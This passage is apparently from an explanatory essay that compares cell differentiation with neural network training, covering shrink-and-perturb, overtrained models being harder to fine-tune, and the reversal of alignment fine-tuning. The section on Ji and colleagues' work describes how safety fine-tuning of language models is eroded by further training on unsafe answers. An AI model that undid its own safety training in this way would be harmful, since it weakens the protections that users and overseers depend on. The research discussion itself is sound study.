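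Ash and Adams also offer a remedy, which they call shrink and perturb. Before each new round, the engineer multiplies every weight by a number below 1 and adds a little noise. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) describes the noise as a scaled set of fresh starting weights. In a simple ReLU network, shrinking preserves the ranking of the answers but lowers the network's confidence. If a two-layer network gives two classes scores of 8 and 4, the usual formula converts them to a probability of 98% for the first class. Halving every weight divides the scores by four, to 2 and 1. The first class still ranks higher, but its probability falls to 73%.

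The remedy also evens out the gradients from old and new examples, which would otherwise be much larger for the new ones. In landscape terms, it moves the weights part of the way back towards their starting region while preserving most of the network's learned behaviour.

### When longer pretraining makes damage easier

Waddington's valleys deepen on the way down, so a ball near the bottom should be harder to disturb. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that long pretraining can instead make a language model easier to disturb. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards it was up to 3% worse on a test of instruction-following, and it also did worse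 on several tests of reasoning and general knowledge.

The checkpoints came from a single run whose learning rate was falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. To remove this problem, the team pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. Longer pretraining again led to more damage, both from fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate and from random noise added to the weights.

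The earlier two-layer linear network, with modes of strength 3 and 1, shows how this can happen. Adding independent noise with a variance of 0.5 to every weight gives the following average loss.

| Modes learned | Loss without noise | Average loss with noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| The stronger mode | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Both modes | 0 | 5.0 |

Each mode the network learns reduces its error but also gives it larger weights, which magnify the effect of the noise. In Springer and colleagues' formula, learning a mode of strength σ helps the disturbed network only if σ is greater than 2dγ², where d is the number of inputs and γ² is the variance of the noise. With two inputs and a variance of 0.5, the threshold is 2, and learning the weaker mode increases the error overall. If the variance is 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.4 and learning both modes is best.

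The formula also explains why smaller fine-tuning steps reduce the damage, though they may leave the network worse at the new task. Even when Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each new task, longer pretraining eventually hurt performance in several cases.

The evidence for the mechanism is strong in small models, but it is less clear whether the mechanism matters in large ones, since the team saw no such decline in a 7-billion-weight model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The results also show a weakness in the deep-valley picture. Steep walls return the weights to the valley floor while training continues on the original data. Fine-tuning replaces those data, so nothing pulls the weights back, and the steepness makes each step away more damaging to the old abilities.

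### Returning to pretrained behaviour

Fine-tuned behaviour can be fragile too. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied alignment, here meaning fine-tuning a language model to behave as people intend, for example by giving safe answers. They call a model's tendency to revert to its pretrained behaviour under further training "elasticity".

One experiment used three successive saved stages of a fine-tuned model. Later stages were trained on answers from earlier ones (backwards), and earlier stages on answers from later ones (forwards). Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little, as in one case where the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The lower loss may only mean that the earlier stages' answers were easier to predict.

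In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned two models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models given more safe or positive examples started the second stage with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But training on unsafe answers should make a model less safe whether or not it has any tendency to revert. Further training on unrelated data would be a better test of whether pretrained behaviour comes back by itself.

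Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring. But their theorem concerns a model trained on all the datasets together, and in ordinary fine-tuning the pretraining data are absent, so they can't pull the weights back. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning moves the weights only a short distance, so a little more training can undo its effects. This would fit the small distances that Neyshabur and colleagues measured, though they studied image classifiers.

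### Four meanings of "irreversible"

Researchers use "irreversible" for several kinds of change, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

| Meaning | Example in cells | Example in networks |
|---|---|---|
| No downhill route leads back | A mature frog egg stays mature after the hormone is gone | Gradient flow on a fixed surface never returns to weights with a higher loss |
| A route exists but costs too much | The four factors typically convert at most one cell in a thousand | Warm-started networks that match fresh ones take about as long to train |
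| An old ability is gone | Embryonic tissue stops responding to the organizer | A fine-tuned language model becomes worse at predicting general text |
| Traces remain after an apparent reversal | Induced stem cells keep some marks of their former tissue | A network trained first on blurred images makes more errors even after long training on clear ones |

Changing the conditions can open a downhill route where none existed, as the four reprogramming factors do for a fibroblast. How much effort reprogramming takes depends on the method, and better protocols have made it far more efficient. A system can also regain an old ability without returning to its old state. For example, a network retrained on its original data may recover its earlier accuracy with quite different weights, and those weights may still contain traces of the training in between.

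Networks also have a form of reversal that cells lack. If an engineer has saved a checkpoint, loading it restores the earlier weights exactly. This replaces the current weights rather than moving them back across the loss surface, so the network loses everything it has learned since the checkpoint. A biologist can freeze some cells early and thaw them later, but that doesn't return the related cells that went on to specialize to their earlier state.
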